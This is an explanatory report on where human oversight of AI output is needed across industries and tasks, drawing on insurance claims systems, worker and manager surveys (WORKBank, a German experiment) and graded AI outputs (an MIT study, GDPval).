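# Where Human Oversight of AI Is Needed, by Industry and Task

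## What it means for a task to need human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is work people do to catch, correct or prevent bad results from an AI system in a specific task. It takes skilled people's time and slows the work down, so companies, regulators and researchers try to establish where it is necessary. They often make claims about whole industries or occupations, such as that insurance needs oversight or that programming mostly doesn't. Nobody can test such a claim without knowing what kind of need it refers to and what the human would do.

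An insurer might use an AI system to draft letters to people who have made a claim and to propose how much to pay them. AI systems already do both tasks, though at different companies. The chief executive of Allstate, a large American insurer, said in January 2025 that its 15,000 customer service agents were using AI to write emails about claims (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans*, 2025). *Claim Denied* (Tangermann) quotes another Allstate executive as saying that claim agents still check the drafts for accuracy, though the company's press office disputed the newspaper report that the quotation came from.

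Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system for handling insurance claims. The German insurer launched it in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. The system has seven AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps. One checks the policy, one checks whether there was a storm, others look for fraud and work out the amount, and the last writes a summary. A human claims handler then decides whether to pay, less than five minutes after the customer filed the claim.

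### Quality, safety and accountability

The letters may need human oversight because too many of them are poor. A draft might give the wrong date for the storm or explain an exclusion in jargon, and a member of staff has to correct it before it goes out. This need is about quality, so it shrinks as models improve and their output falls short of what the job requires less often.

The need for oversight on safety grounds depends on how much harm an error would do, even if errors are rare. If the system wrongly refuses a claim for a burnt-out house, a family may have nowhere to live during the dispute. An insurer could reasonably want a person to check every such refusal from a system that gets 99 in 100 right, while letting a much less accurate program send appointment reminders without review.

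A task may also need human oversight because somebody must answer for the decision, to the customer or to a court. In Allianz's Australian claims system, this is almost the only reason. Allianz's example is a claim for 250 dollars' worth of food after a 20-hour power cut. A mistake over that amount would not ruin anyone, and the company does not suggest that the software often gets the amount wrong. But "payout decisions are never automated", and a claims professional is responsible for them.

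Requiring a person to decide on every payment in the Australian system is partly a choice. Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Those were also simple, everyday claims, so the stakes alone are unlikely to explain why only the Australian system requires a person's decision before paying. Allianz's accounts of that system also differ. The earlier one said a person decided on every payment, while the later one mentions only that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. It is unclear from the outside whether the rule changed or one account is incomplete.

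Several of these reasons can apply to a single decision, but they need different remedies. A better model may write letters that need no correction, but the accountability rule would still apply. If a reviewer only improves the wording of a letter refusing a valid claim, the customer is still wrongly refused.

### Oversight, involvement and the loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition, developed at a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.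 Because oversight must be deliberate, an employee who happens to notice an odd letter is not overseeing the system. The organisation has to give someone the role, train them for it and let them act.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight similarly in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), as at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It warns that adding a human to the process does not by itself produce better outcomes, and that an organisation should not use that person to deflect responsibility for the system's decisions. People may also accept a wrong output because a machine produced it, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

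Human involvement is broader than oversight because it covers any part a person plays in a task done with AI, including some of the work itself. A claims handler who rings a customer about a missing receipt is involved in the claim, but she is not checking the software. Gaube and colleagues draw this distinction between a "task layer", where people and the AI system do the job, and an "oversight layer", where people monitor that work. One person can have a role in both layers, like a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrides its mistakes.

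In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked American workers how much collaboration with an AI system a task would need. Workers answered on the five-level Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1 (no human involvement) to H5 (human involvement essential). The scale measures involvement, which can include more than oversight, so a high rating may mean either that the AI's output needs careful checking or that the task consists largely of talking to people.

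A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve or correct each output before it takes effect, and a human on the loop when it acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches the arrangement to the risk, with examples from clinical trials. A researcher confirms the AI's choice of participants (in the loop), while software processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes on only the ones it cannot handle (on the loop). The paper also uses "human in command" for people's ultimate authority over a system, even one that runs autonomously.

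Companies use these labels loosely. Allianz calls its general principle "human-in-the-loop oversight" but defines it as designated people who monitor the AI's use and can intervene, which is a human on the loop. Its automated claims processing is a mixture, since the software handles high-confidence cases and sends uncertain ones to staff. That works only if the software's confidence is low in the cases it would get wrong, and the EDPS cautions that automated systems often cannot reliably assess their own limits.

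A person can review an AI system's output before it takes effect, monitor the system while it runs, or audit its results afterwards. The EDPS regards oversight of a live system as the most consequential kind, because a person can still stop a decision before it hurts anybody. An auditor looking at three months of refused claims, however, can see that the system refuses too many from a particular district, which a handler looking at a single claim cannot. The audit comes too late to help those customers unless someone reopens their cases, but it can still lead to changes in the system. Allianz's dashboards, which compare AI outputs with the actual outcomes of claims, serve a similar purpose while the system is running.

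### Levels of assessment

Researchers have assessed the need for a human at several levels, and a result at one of them may not hold at another.

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One piece of work within a job | Writing the letter that explains a refusal |
| Use case | One AI system applied to one purpose in one organisation | Allianz's food-spoilage system in Australia |
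| Occupation | People who do the same job, wherever they work | Claims adjusters |
| Job family | A broad group of related occupations | Business and financial operations |
| Industry | Organisations that sell the same kind of product or service | Insurance |
| Firm | One company, with all its occupations and use cases | Allianz |

Quality, potential harm and responsibility can differ from one task to the next, so it makes the most sense to assess the need for oversight by task or use case. Shao and colleagues chose tasks as their unit of analysis because tasks within one profession can vary significantly. Work varies even more within a firm. Allianz (2026) counted more than 900 registered AI use cases worldwide, and no single answer about oversight could fit them all.

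Job families group occupations by the kind of work people do, though they are easy to mistake for industries. The 22 families come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. An insurer employs claims adjusters (business and financial operations), claims clerks (office and administrative support) and lawyers (legal), who all work in the insurance industry but belong to three different job families. The legal family includes lawyers at insurers, banks and ministries, but excludes the secretaries and accountants at a law firm. A result for "Legal" therefore covers legal work in any industry, rather than all the work done at law firms.

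The confusion arises easily because the research uses "sector" for groups of occupations. Shao and colleagues use the word this way, and *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) refers to "22 total sectors in O*NET". Occupations within a group can also differ. In one "sector", the AI experts whom Shao and colleagues consulted put computer programmers mostly at H1 and information technology project managers mostly at H4.

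### From occupation scores to an industry score

Many industry figures are built up from figures for occupations. *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) presents a widely applicable version of this method, and *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) adapts it to language models. The method starts with 10 applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension. Crowdsourced survey participants rated how closely each application relates to each ability, and the sum of an ability's ratings is its exposure score. An occupation's score is the average over its abilities, weighted by how prevalent and important each one is in the job. The 2023 version counts only the ratings for language modelling.

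The step to an industry is another weighted average. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) gives the formula for a sector *s*:

$$\bar{x}_s = \frac{\sum_{i \in s} x_i \, w_i}{\sum_{i \in s} w_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of occupation *i* and $w_i$ is the number of people in the industry who work in that occupation. In an invented example, an insurance industry employs 600 clerks (score 0.3), 300 adjusters (0.6) and 100 lawyers (0.9). The industry score is (180 + 180 + 90) / 1,000, or 0.45. If 400 of the clerks became adjusters, it would rise to 0.57, even though no occupation's score had changed.

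So the weights matter a great deal. A plain average of the three occupations would give 0.60, because it would count 100 lawyers as much as 600 clerks. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which compares countries, has to use plain averages to get from 3,265 task scores to 427 occupations and then to 40 broader groups, because its employment data are no finer than those groups. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) checks the effect of the weights directly by combining the same task labels with different employment figures, and finds that the totals can shift, especially at the occupation level.

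No choice of weights removes all the uncertainty in an industry's score. The energy study resamples the occupations in each sector 10,000 times to measure how much the sector's score depends on the mix. The resulting interval doesn't account for errors in the occupation scores. If the score for adjusters is wrong, the industry score will be wrong too, even if it varies little across the samples.

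Moreover, these studies average exposure, meaning how relevant AI is to the work. Felten and colleagues chose the word to stay neutral on whether AI replaces people or helps them. Legal services ranked first on their 2023 industry list, followed by securities, insurance agencies and brokerages, and insurance funds. An insurer can learn from this ranking that language models matter to its business, but not whether anyone should check the output.

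An oversight score could go into the same formula, but averaging suits only some kinds of need. An average rate of unusable drafts is at least meaningful. An average of harm can hide one dangerous task among a thousand low-risk ones, and accountability attaches to particular decisions, which headcounts do not measure. Employment weights also count people rather than AI outputs, so they leave out the pet claims that Allianz pays automatically, without a claims handler, even though those claims may need oversight.

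### Kinds of evidence

Research on where AI needs a human draws on six kinds of evidence, and they do not all bear on the same need.

Stated judgements come from asking workers, managers or AI experts, as Shao and colleagues did. Their answers can reflect any of the three reasons (quality, safety and accountability), but a single rating does not separate them. This evidence also cannot establish that the AI's output is actually poor.

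Graded outputs can show that a task needs human oversight to ensure quality. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated AI responses to realistic work tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. Across all models and tasks, 60% of responses reached that mark. The other 40% are evidence of a need for oversight of quality. The grades don't show whether a failed response would have caused embarrassment or a death, or who would have been accountable for it.

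Observed practice shows what organisations do with systems already in use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74% of survey respondents relied on people to check the outputs of AI agents, whether during development or in live use. Such figures show that review takes place but not the reason for it, which could be any of the three needs or habit. Similarly, a firm that reviews nothing may be reckless or may have a very good system.

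Official registers list AI uses that public bodies or regulated firms have declared, sometimes with a risk category or the safeguards in place. They can show which uses an authority considers risky and which organisation is responsible, but they rarely show how good the AI's output is.

Legal duties are the most direct evidence of accountability. If the law requires a person to oversee a system, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, the organisation needs that person even if the system performs extremely well. The duty also reflects how much harm lawmakers think the system could cause, but it doesn't measure how often the system errs.

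Finally, evidence of error costs comes from sources such as court cases, incident reports and studies of patient harm. These sources are relevant to safety because they show how much harm a mistake can do. But a list of serious mistakes does not show how often they happen, because it leaves out the cases where nothing went wrong. A firm needs to know both the frequency and the cost of mistakes to judge whether review is worth its price.

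## What workers, experts and managers say needs a human

To survey people about where AI needs a human, researchers choose tasks, describe them, pick people to rate them, set a rating scale, and combine the ratings into a score. Two large studies have done this. Shao and colleagues asked American workers and AI experts about hundreds of tasks and published the answers as a database called WORKBank. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked German managers how important it would be for a person to review AI output, and randomly varied the description of the work to see whether the answers changed.

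### From a list of tasks to a score

To build WORKBank, Shao and colleagues started from the 18,796 task statements in O\*NET. They used the language model GPT-4o to select occupations that mainly involve computers and tasks that a person can finish on one, and kept only tasks that people do at least monthly. This left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. WORKBank therefore excludes physical tasks such as lifting patients or repairing roofs.

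Raters read a one-sentence description of each task. One task for credit analysts is to analyse "credit data and financial statements to determine the degree of risk" in lending money. The description doesn't include the size of the loan, which AI system would do the analysis, or who would lose money if the analysis were wrong. Raters have to fill in these details, so two credit analysts may disagree about the need for a human just because one pictured a car loan and the other a loan for a new factory.

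The team recruited workers between January and May 2025, mostly through the online platforms Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn. Workers rated only tasks from their own occupation that they had done before, and 1,678 people supplied 7,016 ratings. After dropping occupations with fewer than ten respondents, the team had 1,500 workers, 844 tasks and 104 occupations. It also recruited 52 AI experts, from doctoral students to engineers at companies such as Google, and at least two of them rated each task.

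These totals are large, but each task got few ratings. Even if all 7,016 ratings had counted, the 844 tasks would have averaged only about eight each. Workers most wanted to automate scheduling appointments with clients, a task done by tax preparers. It averaged a perfect 5, but only ten tax preparers took part, so at most ten people rated it. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) describes a smaller survey with similar steps, in which 202 workers rated 171 tasks. For each task, that survey required only three people who knew it very well.

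WORKBank's workers first talked about their job in a short recorded interview. They also considered how much they enjoyed each task, whether they feared losing their job, and how much the task depended on expertise, high-stakes decisions or dealing with people. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do the task and how much human involvement it would need. For each task, the team averaged the ratings of desire for AI and used the level of human involvement that most raters chose.

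### What workers want AI to take over

Workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, giving them an average rating above 3 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6.2% averaged 2 or less. In 69.4% of the responses with a rating of 3 or higher, workers said that automation would free up their time for higher-value work. Workers in arts, design and media were the least keen, with average ratings above 3 for 17.1% of their tasks.

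The survey asked workers how much they would want an AI system to do a task if it could do it completely. Because they had to assume that the system worked, we can't tell from their answers whether anyone should check it, or conclude that the remaining 53.9% of tasks are the ones that need a human.

People also want to keep some tasks for reasons unrelated to errors. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a rank correlation of −0.28) and tasks where they worried about being replaced (−0.22). Editors gave an average of 1.60 to writing stories and articles, and graphic designers gave 1.78 to creating designs, which are tasks that many people entered those professions to do.

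Conversely, workers may be happy to hand over a task that still needs checking. Among the tasks they most wanted to hand over, keeping files for emergency dispatchers, including the lists of staff to call out, ranked second (4.67), and recording corrections to people's pay ranked third (4.60). An out-of-date call-out list could delay help in an emergency, and a payroll mistake can leave someone without enough money for rent, so it would be reasonable to want a person to check both, even if the work is dull.

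Workers' desire for automation was only weakly correlated (0.17) with experts' ratings of what AI could do. For 31.6% of the tasks, experts rated AI's capability as high but workers' desire for automation was low. Shao and colleagues call this the "red light" zone, because workers may resist AI there even if it works.

### How much involvement people thought necessary

The Human Agency Scale comes closer to measuring need, because its question asked what collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". The five levels are:

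| Level | Collaboration needed | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | None | The AI agent does the whole task by itself |
| H2 | Limited | The agent needs a little human input to perform at its best |
| H3 | Moderate | The person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | Considerable | The agent needs human input to complete the task successfully |
| H5 | Essential | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement |

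Workers mostly placed their tasks in the middle of the scale. H3 was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations, and only editors predominantly chose H5. The AI experts rated the level feasible with the systems of the time. They put mathematicians and aerospace engineers at H5 and 16 occupations, including travel agents and proofreaders, mainly at H1. Shao and colleagues conclude that occupations with more routine tasks and easily verified results tend to need less human involvement.

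Both groups said that tasks at H5 depended heavily on communication between people. The tasks that experts rated H5 also required a lot of specialist knowledge. These ratings cover every kind of human involvement, not just oversight.

But a low rating can hide a need for oversight. A handler who only approves or refuses claims prepared by Allianz's Australian system could fairly rate the task H2 (limited collaboration), even if no payment goes out without the handler's decision.

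In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents at work and in everyday life, from booking travel to managing money. In their written answers, participants often wanted the AI to do much of the task while a person kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. Wheeler and colleagues therefore treat who does the work and who has authority over it as separate questions, whereas the Human Agency Scale combines them into one number.

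WORKBank's survey included a question that could help separate them. Workers who chose H3 or above also ticked reasons the task would need collaboration. The options included checking the quality of the result, keeping control of high-stakes decisions, and handling nuanced communication. A firm interested in oversight could learn more from those reasons than from the level they chose.

It is also unclear whether workers rated what was necessary or what they would like. The question was about need, but Shao and colleagues call the result the "worker-desired" level. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which reuses the data, describes it as the human involvement that workers "would like to retain". *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* used almost the same question and also treated workers' answers as preferences.

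### Where workers and experts disagreed

Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5%, and on the project's website Shao and colleagues report a gap of two levels for 16.4%. For about a quarter of tasks, the experts thought more human involvement was necessary than the workers did.

Six of the ten occupations with the widest disagreement show that it ran in both directions:

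| Occupation | Level most common among workers | Level most common among experts |
|---|---|---|
| Power distributors and dispatchers | H4 | H3 |
| Medical transcriptionists | H2 | H1 |
| Financial examiners | H4 | H1 |
| Public relations specialists | H3 | H4 |
| Aerospace engineers | H3 | H5 |
| Lawyers | H3 | H2 |

The ranking compares the full spread of levels across an occupation's tasks, so power dispatchers, who control the flow of electricity through the grid, come first even though their most common levels are only one apart.

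Financial examiners check whether banks and other financial institutions obey the law. Most of them thought AI would need considerable human input, while most of the experts thought it would need none. The experts probably knew more about the software, and the examiners knew more about what happens when someone overlooks a violation. Neither group graded any AI output for the survey, so its results don't show who was right.

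Aerospace engineers were content with an equal partnership in work that the experts thought AI could not do without continuous human involvement. This suggests that workers were not only defending their jobs, because they would then have asked for more human involvement than the experts in every case. The engineers may have been thinking of routine calculations and the experts of the hardest design problems, but this cannot be confirmed from the ratings alone.

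### How consistent the ratings are

The experts did not agree closely with one another either. Their ratings on the Human Agency Scale had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.511, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, even though the team used extra reviews to keep the ratings of each task reasonably close.

For the workers, Shao and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in desire for automation came from the tasks themselves. Their model treats each rating as the sum of three parts: the effect of the worker's characteristics and attitudes, an effect of the task, and a residual for everything else. The task effects had a variance of 0.066 and the residual had a variance of 1.254. The tasks' variance share, leaving aside the characteristics in the model, is therefore:

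$$\frac{0.066}{0.066 + 1.254} = 0.05$$

Differences between tasks accounted for only 5% of the remaining variation. The other 95% came from differences between ratings of the same task, whether because people's jobs and opinions differed or because they answered carelessly.

Averaging the ratings partly cancels out these differences. With eight ratings per task, the residual variance of the average would fall to 1.254 / 8, or about 0.157, and the tasks' share of the variance would rise to about 30%. Most of the variation between task averages would still come from something other than the tasks, so a firm should not rely on any one task's exact rank.

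The team also repeated the calculation for 238 tasks on which workers agreed relatively well and whose average rating was far from the overall mean. The tasks' share rose to 40.5%, but selecting tasks for agreement is bound to raise the figure and does not make the ratings of the other 606 tasks more reliable. It is more reassuring that the split between the zones of desire and capability barely changed in the smaller set.

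Desire for automation also varied with workers' income and experience. With other characteristics held constant, people who earned more than $529,000 a year rated their desire for automation 0.69 points higher than people who earned less than $30,000. People with more than ten years' experience rated it 0.23 points higher than those with one or two. A different mix of respondents could therefore change a task's score even if the task and technology stayed the same. These estimates apply only to desire, and Human Agency Scale ratings may vary more or less between workers.

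### A German experiment on human review

Rost and Stephany asked about oversight more directly. They added questions to a quarterly business survey by ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, which contacted 11,748 firms by post in the summer of 2026. The final sample has 1,435 firms, all with at least five employees: 768 in the information economy, which includes software companies, media agencies and tax consultants, and 667 manufacturers. The survey goes to chief executives, and in an earlier round about 73% of respondents were chief executives or members of the executive board.

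Every manager imagined that the company had a long-term need for extra capacity and read one of two randomly assigned descriptions of the work. In one version, the company needed help with "standardised, clearly structured tasks that are typically performed by entry-level employees". The examples were maintaining data, simple research, standardised analyses and recurring customer enquiries. In the other version, entry-level employees would also typically do the tasks, but these "require professional judgement, contextual knowledge, and independent problem-solving". The examples were interpreting information, preparing individual recommendations and handling more complex customer enquiries.

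Managers then rated how important it would be to them "that AI-generated results for such tasks be critically reviewed by a human", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important), or ticked that their company generally did not use AI. Each firm received one of two descriptions of the work at random, so a difference between the two groups' average ratings most likely comes from the description rather than the kind of firm. Rost and Stephany registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not fit them to the results.

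Managers wanted a person to review AI's output even when the job was to maintain data. Their average rating for this was 4.32 for standardised tasks and about 0.15 points higher for complex ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.25, so the effect is probably real but small. Describing the work as complex had a much larger effect on whether managers would use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. That rating fell by 0.54 points, from an average of 3.21 for standardised tasks.

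The scale may have kept the effect small. An average of 4.32 means that at least 32% of managers chose 5, the highest score, and a manager who would give standardised work a 5 cannot rate complex work any higher. The experiment could therefore miss a large difference in how much review managers think the two kinds of work need. A second analysis, which did not assume equal distances between the points on the scale, also found a positive effect, but it cannot detect differences that the scale did not let managers record.

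Managers could also call review very important without weighing the time it takes, because the question did not mention the reviewer's hours. Nor did it cover how much of the output a person should read, so a manager who would check one customer record in a hundred and another who would check them all could both answer 5. The high average shows that managers value human review in principle, but it helps little in deciding how many reviewers a firm should employ.

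Rost and Stephany found that managers rated review as more important for complex work, with no significant difference in the size of this increase between the information economy and manufacturing, or between small and large firms. The estimates for the separate groups were imprecise, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Managers in the two sectors may still have differed in how important they thought review was overall, although industry and firm size together explained only about 4% of the variation in their answers.

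Complex work involved judgement, context and independence, and its description used different examples, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences made managers want more review. Rost and Stephany had expected an effect because errors in context-dependent work may be harder to detect and do more harm, but they did not test that explanation. Both descriptions were also of entry-level work, and managers might have responded more strongly to a wider contrast, such as updating an address versus approving a mortgage.

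Finally, the scenario was hypothetical, and the questionnaire did not name an AI system. Some managers may have pictured a chatbot, and others software that processes invoices. These differences do not bias the 0.15-point effect if they are balanced between the two groups, but the average of 4.32 depends on which systems the managers had in mind.

### Experience, self-interest and older models

People with more experience of AI may want to give it more work and still think it important to check the results. In the German survey, managers rated review 0.06 points higher for each additional type of AI, out of six, that their firm used. Managers at firms with more types of AI were also more willing to use it instead of hiring. Managers' own frequent use of AI made no difference to how they rated review. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task were more willing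 to automate it. These findings don't establish cause and effect, since firms that are good at reviewing AI output may also be quicker to adopt it.

Inexperience is harder to correct for. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that workers may not have known what AI could do. As one safeguard, they required at least ten respondents per occupation. This limits the influence of one badly informed person, but it does not help if the whole occupation shares the same misunderstanding. The AI experts may never have done the work they were rating.

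Each group also has something to gain from its answer. Among the WORKBank participants, 28.0% expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their work, and 23.0% of those feared losing their jobs. A worker with that fear has a reason to exaggerate the need for a human. Shao and colleagues warn that some participants may also have withheld honest answers because they worried about surveillance. People who build AI agents have a reason to think well of them. Managers save money if they need fewer reviewers, but they have to deal with the customer when something goes wrong.

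Workers with an interest in the outcome can still be right. Among those who voiced fears or negative feelings, 45.0% cited a lack of trust in AI's accuracy or reliability, which was a more common concern than job loss. Another worker, who imagined AI as a research assistant, said "I review every answer because we cannot rely on its accuracy". That is a much more precise reason for oversight than a number on a scale. Yet even a worker with no stake in the answer may not know how review will work once the firm has installed a system. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that studies of preferences mainly examine what workers want AI to do, and rarely follow workers who have to use a system under their employer's rules about authority and accountability.

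Some of the answers will also go out of date sooner than others. WORKBank's last responses date from May 2025, about a year before the German survey began, and Shao and colleagues present them as a picture of AI in early 2025. The experts' ratings are likely to go out of date fastest, because they depend on what AI systems could do at the time. Workers' ratings may last longer, depending on why they gave them. For example, a lawyer's H4 rating from March 2025 may be out of date if the lawyer chose it because AI drafts were poor, but not if the reason was that a lawyer must answer for the advice.

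## How often AI output needs human correction, by type of work

The surveys by Shao and colleagues and by Rost and Stephany asked people about AI's work without showing them any of it. Mertens and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected more direct evidence by asking experienced workers to grade AI's answers to written work tasks.

### How the MIT study graded AI answers

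Like WORKBank, the study started from the task statements in O\*NET. Of the 18,786 tasks, the team kept the 11,768 for which GPT-4 estimated that a text-only AI model would cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote six short scenarios for each task and checked that each scenario covered a meaningful part of the task, needed only a written answer and contained all the necessary information.

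One of the tasks is to write three separate restaurant bills for a party of five after the till has broken down. Starters are half price before 6 p.m., food and alcohol are taxed differently, the manager has given away a plate of nachos, and one guest has a $15 gift card. This would take a person about five minutes. Another task, designing a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer's staff, would take a person a week.

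The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Five of them answered each scenario, in no more than 700 words. American workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation each confirmed that a scenario was realistic and representative of the task, then graded all five answers. Workers were not told that AI had written them. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 grades for answers to 12,078 scenarios, which cover 6,648 tasks.

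Workers graded each answer from 1 to 9 as a manager would see it. Answers graded 1 to 3 need substantial or complete rework, those graded 4 to 6 are useful after edits, and those graded 7 to 9 are usable without edits. A 7 meets the minimum requirements, an 8 matches an average worker, and a 9 is better than an average worker. In the restaurant scenario, one model added $6 to each of two bills for half a plate of calamari, although a whole plate cost $6 at happy hour. With tax, each bill was $3.24 too high.

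The overall acceptance rate (the share of usable answers) was 60%. Workers rated 49.7% of answers at least as good as an average worker's and 27% as better. The tenth percentile of the scores was 4, so at most about a tenth of all answers scored 3 or less, and at least three-quarters of the 40% that were rejected needed editing rather than a fresh start.

### Acceptance rates by job family

Acceptance rates differed across O\*NET's 22 job families, but the highest was less than 20 percentage points above the lowest. Half of the families are shown here:

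| Job family | Usable without edits | Number of grades | Average time for a person (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 920 | 5.1 |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 665 | 12.1 |
| Healthcare support | 68.0% | 1,060 | 1.3 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 5,235 | 3.8 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 5,680 | 3.2 |
| Educational instruction and library | 61.0% | 6,050 | 7.5 |
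| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% | 3,955 | 14.1 |
| Management | 56.0% | 6,510 | 16.8 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 5,925 | 13.7 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 5,755 | 20.2 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 600 | 10.1 |

Installation, maintenance and repair came first, but the study covered only the written tasks in this field, which might include preparing an estimate or explaining to a customer what is wrong with a boiler. GPT-4 screened the tasks using instructions that gave hands-on equipment repair as an example of work where a language model saves little or no time, so the screening excluded such tasks. A heating company could use the 69.0% figure when deciding how closely to check AI-written estimates, but it doesn't apply to the repairs themselves.

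Teaching has a similar problem. One task is to help students who need extra support outside class, but its scenario required only an outline of a 30-minute video call with a student revising an essay. A teacher could accept the outline without believing that AI could conduct the call.

The acceptance rate for computer and mathematical work was only 55.6%, whereas the AI experts in Shao and colleagues' survey thought that most of a programmer's tasks needed no human involvement. Part of the difference may come from the format of the MIT test. Its models could only write a text answer, while an AI agent for programming can run its code and fix some errors before anybody sees the result.

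Small gaps between job families mean little. Legal work's last place is based on 600 grades from about 120 workers, who each graded five answers. If those grades were independent, the margin of error would be about four points either way, but it is wider because one person's grades tend to be alike. Life, physical and social science was next lowest at 54.8%, so legal work is probably, but not certainly, last. Job family also accounts for very little of the variation between individual answers, so these averages are a weak guide to any single task.

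### Longer tasks and newer models

A firm might hope to let AI do short tasks alone and have people check only the long ones. The MIT results give this rule little support. For all the models together, the estimated probability that an answer is usable is:

$$P(\text{usable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10} T)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of minutes a person would need for the task. The formula gives an acceptance rate of about 69% for a six-minute task, 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. In half of the job families, the effect of length was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Length also doesn't explain why legal answers did so badly. Legal tasks took a person 10.1 hours on average and construction tasks 12.1, but their acceptance rates were almost 19 points apart.

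Task length may matter more in software than in other work. Mertens and colleagues compare their result with that of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, mostly on programming and research tasks. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length, the MIT estimate implies about 53% for tasks ten times as long, while METR's implies about 34%. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the kind of task may explain the difference. METR's tasks often have one correct result, such as finding a particular bug, while the MIT tasks are more open-ended, and a long answer with a flaw may still be usable.

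The 60% average also understates what recent models can do, because it includes models from 2023. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the acceptance rate for the best models of each period rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that trend has continued, the rate would be about 80% for the best models of late 2026. Mertens and colleagues project acceptance rates of 88% to 97% for most tasks by 2030, but they treat this as an upper bound because progress may slow.

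Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks and, with a few exceptions, across job families. The ranking of job families may therefore stay accurate longer than the success rates. During the study period, even the best models never reached an estimated 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person more than about five minutes.

### Comparing AI's work with a professional's

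*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from OpenAI, uses a different standard, comparing AI's work with that of experienced professionals. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The tasks take a person seven hours on average, and a model often has to read several files and produce a spreadsheet, a slide deck or another finished document.

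*GDPval* uses "sector" to mean industry, unlike WORKBank. But it covers about five occupations per industry, and favours those that account for the most pay and are done mainly on a computer. An industry average would therefore leave out most of that industry's jobs.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a professional and by AI models. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original test, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. CoinGeek reported 38.8% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.

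The other 52.4% of Claude's work did not necessarily need correction, because work can be usable and still lose to a better version. A tie with a professional doesn't guarantee quality either, since the professional's version may also need edits. *GDPval* measures whether AI matches a skilled person, while the MIT study measures whether AI's work meets the requirements of the job.

The comparison also combines different kinds of fault. Claude scored higher than GPT-5, although Claude did particularly well on formatting and slide layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, though all the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. An untidy slide and a wrong total in a tax calculation count equally if each leads the expert to prefer the human version. A firm worried about serious errors would have to count those separately.

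Some of these faults were easy to fix. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues added instructions to check the layout and calculations, the squares disappeared, and the rate at which experts preferred GPT-5's work rose by five percentage points. So how much correction AI output needs depends on how a firm sets up the model as well as on the type of work.

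How often AI output needs correction also depends on what the firm tells the model. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models the full context of each task, and found that performance fell when they provided less. The scenarios in the MIT study were also complete. Employees who leave out background information may have to correct more than either study suggests.

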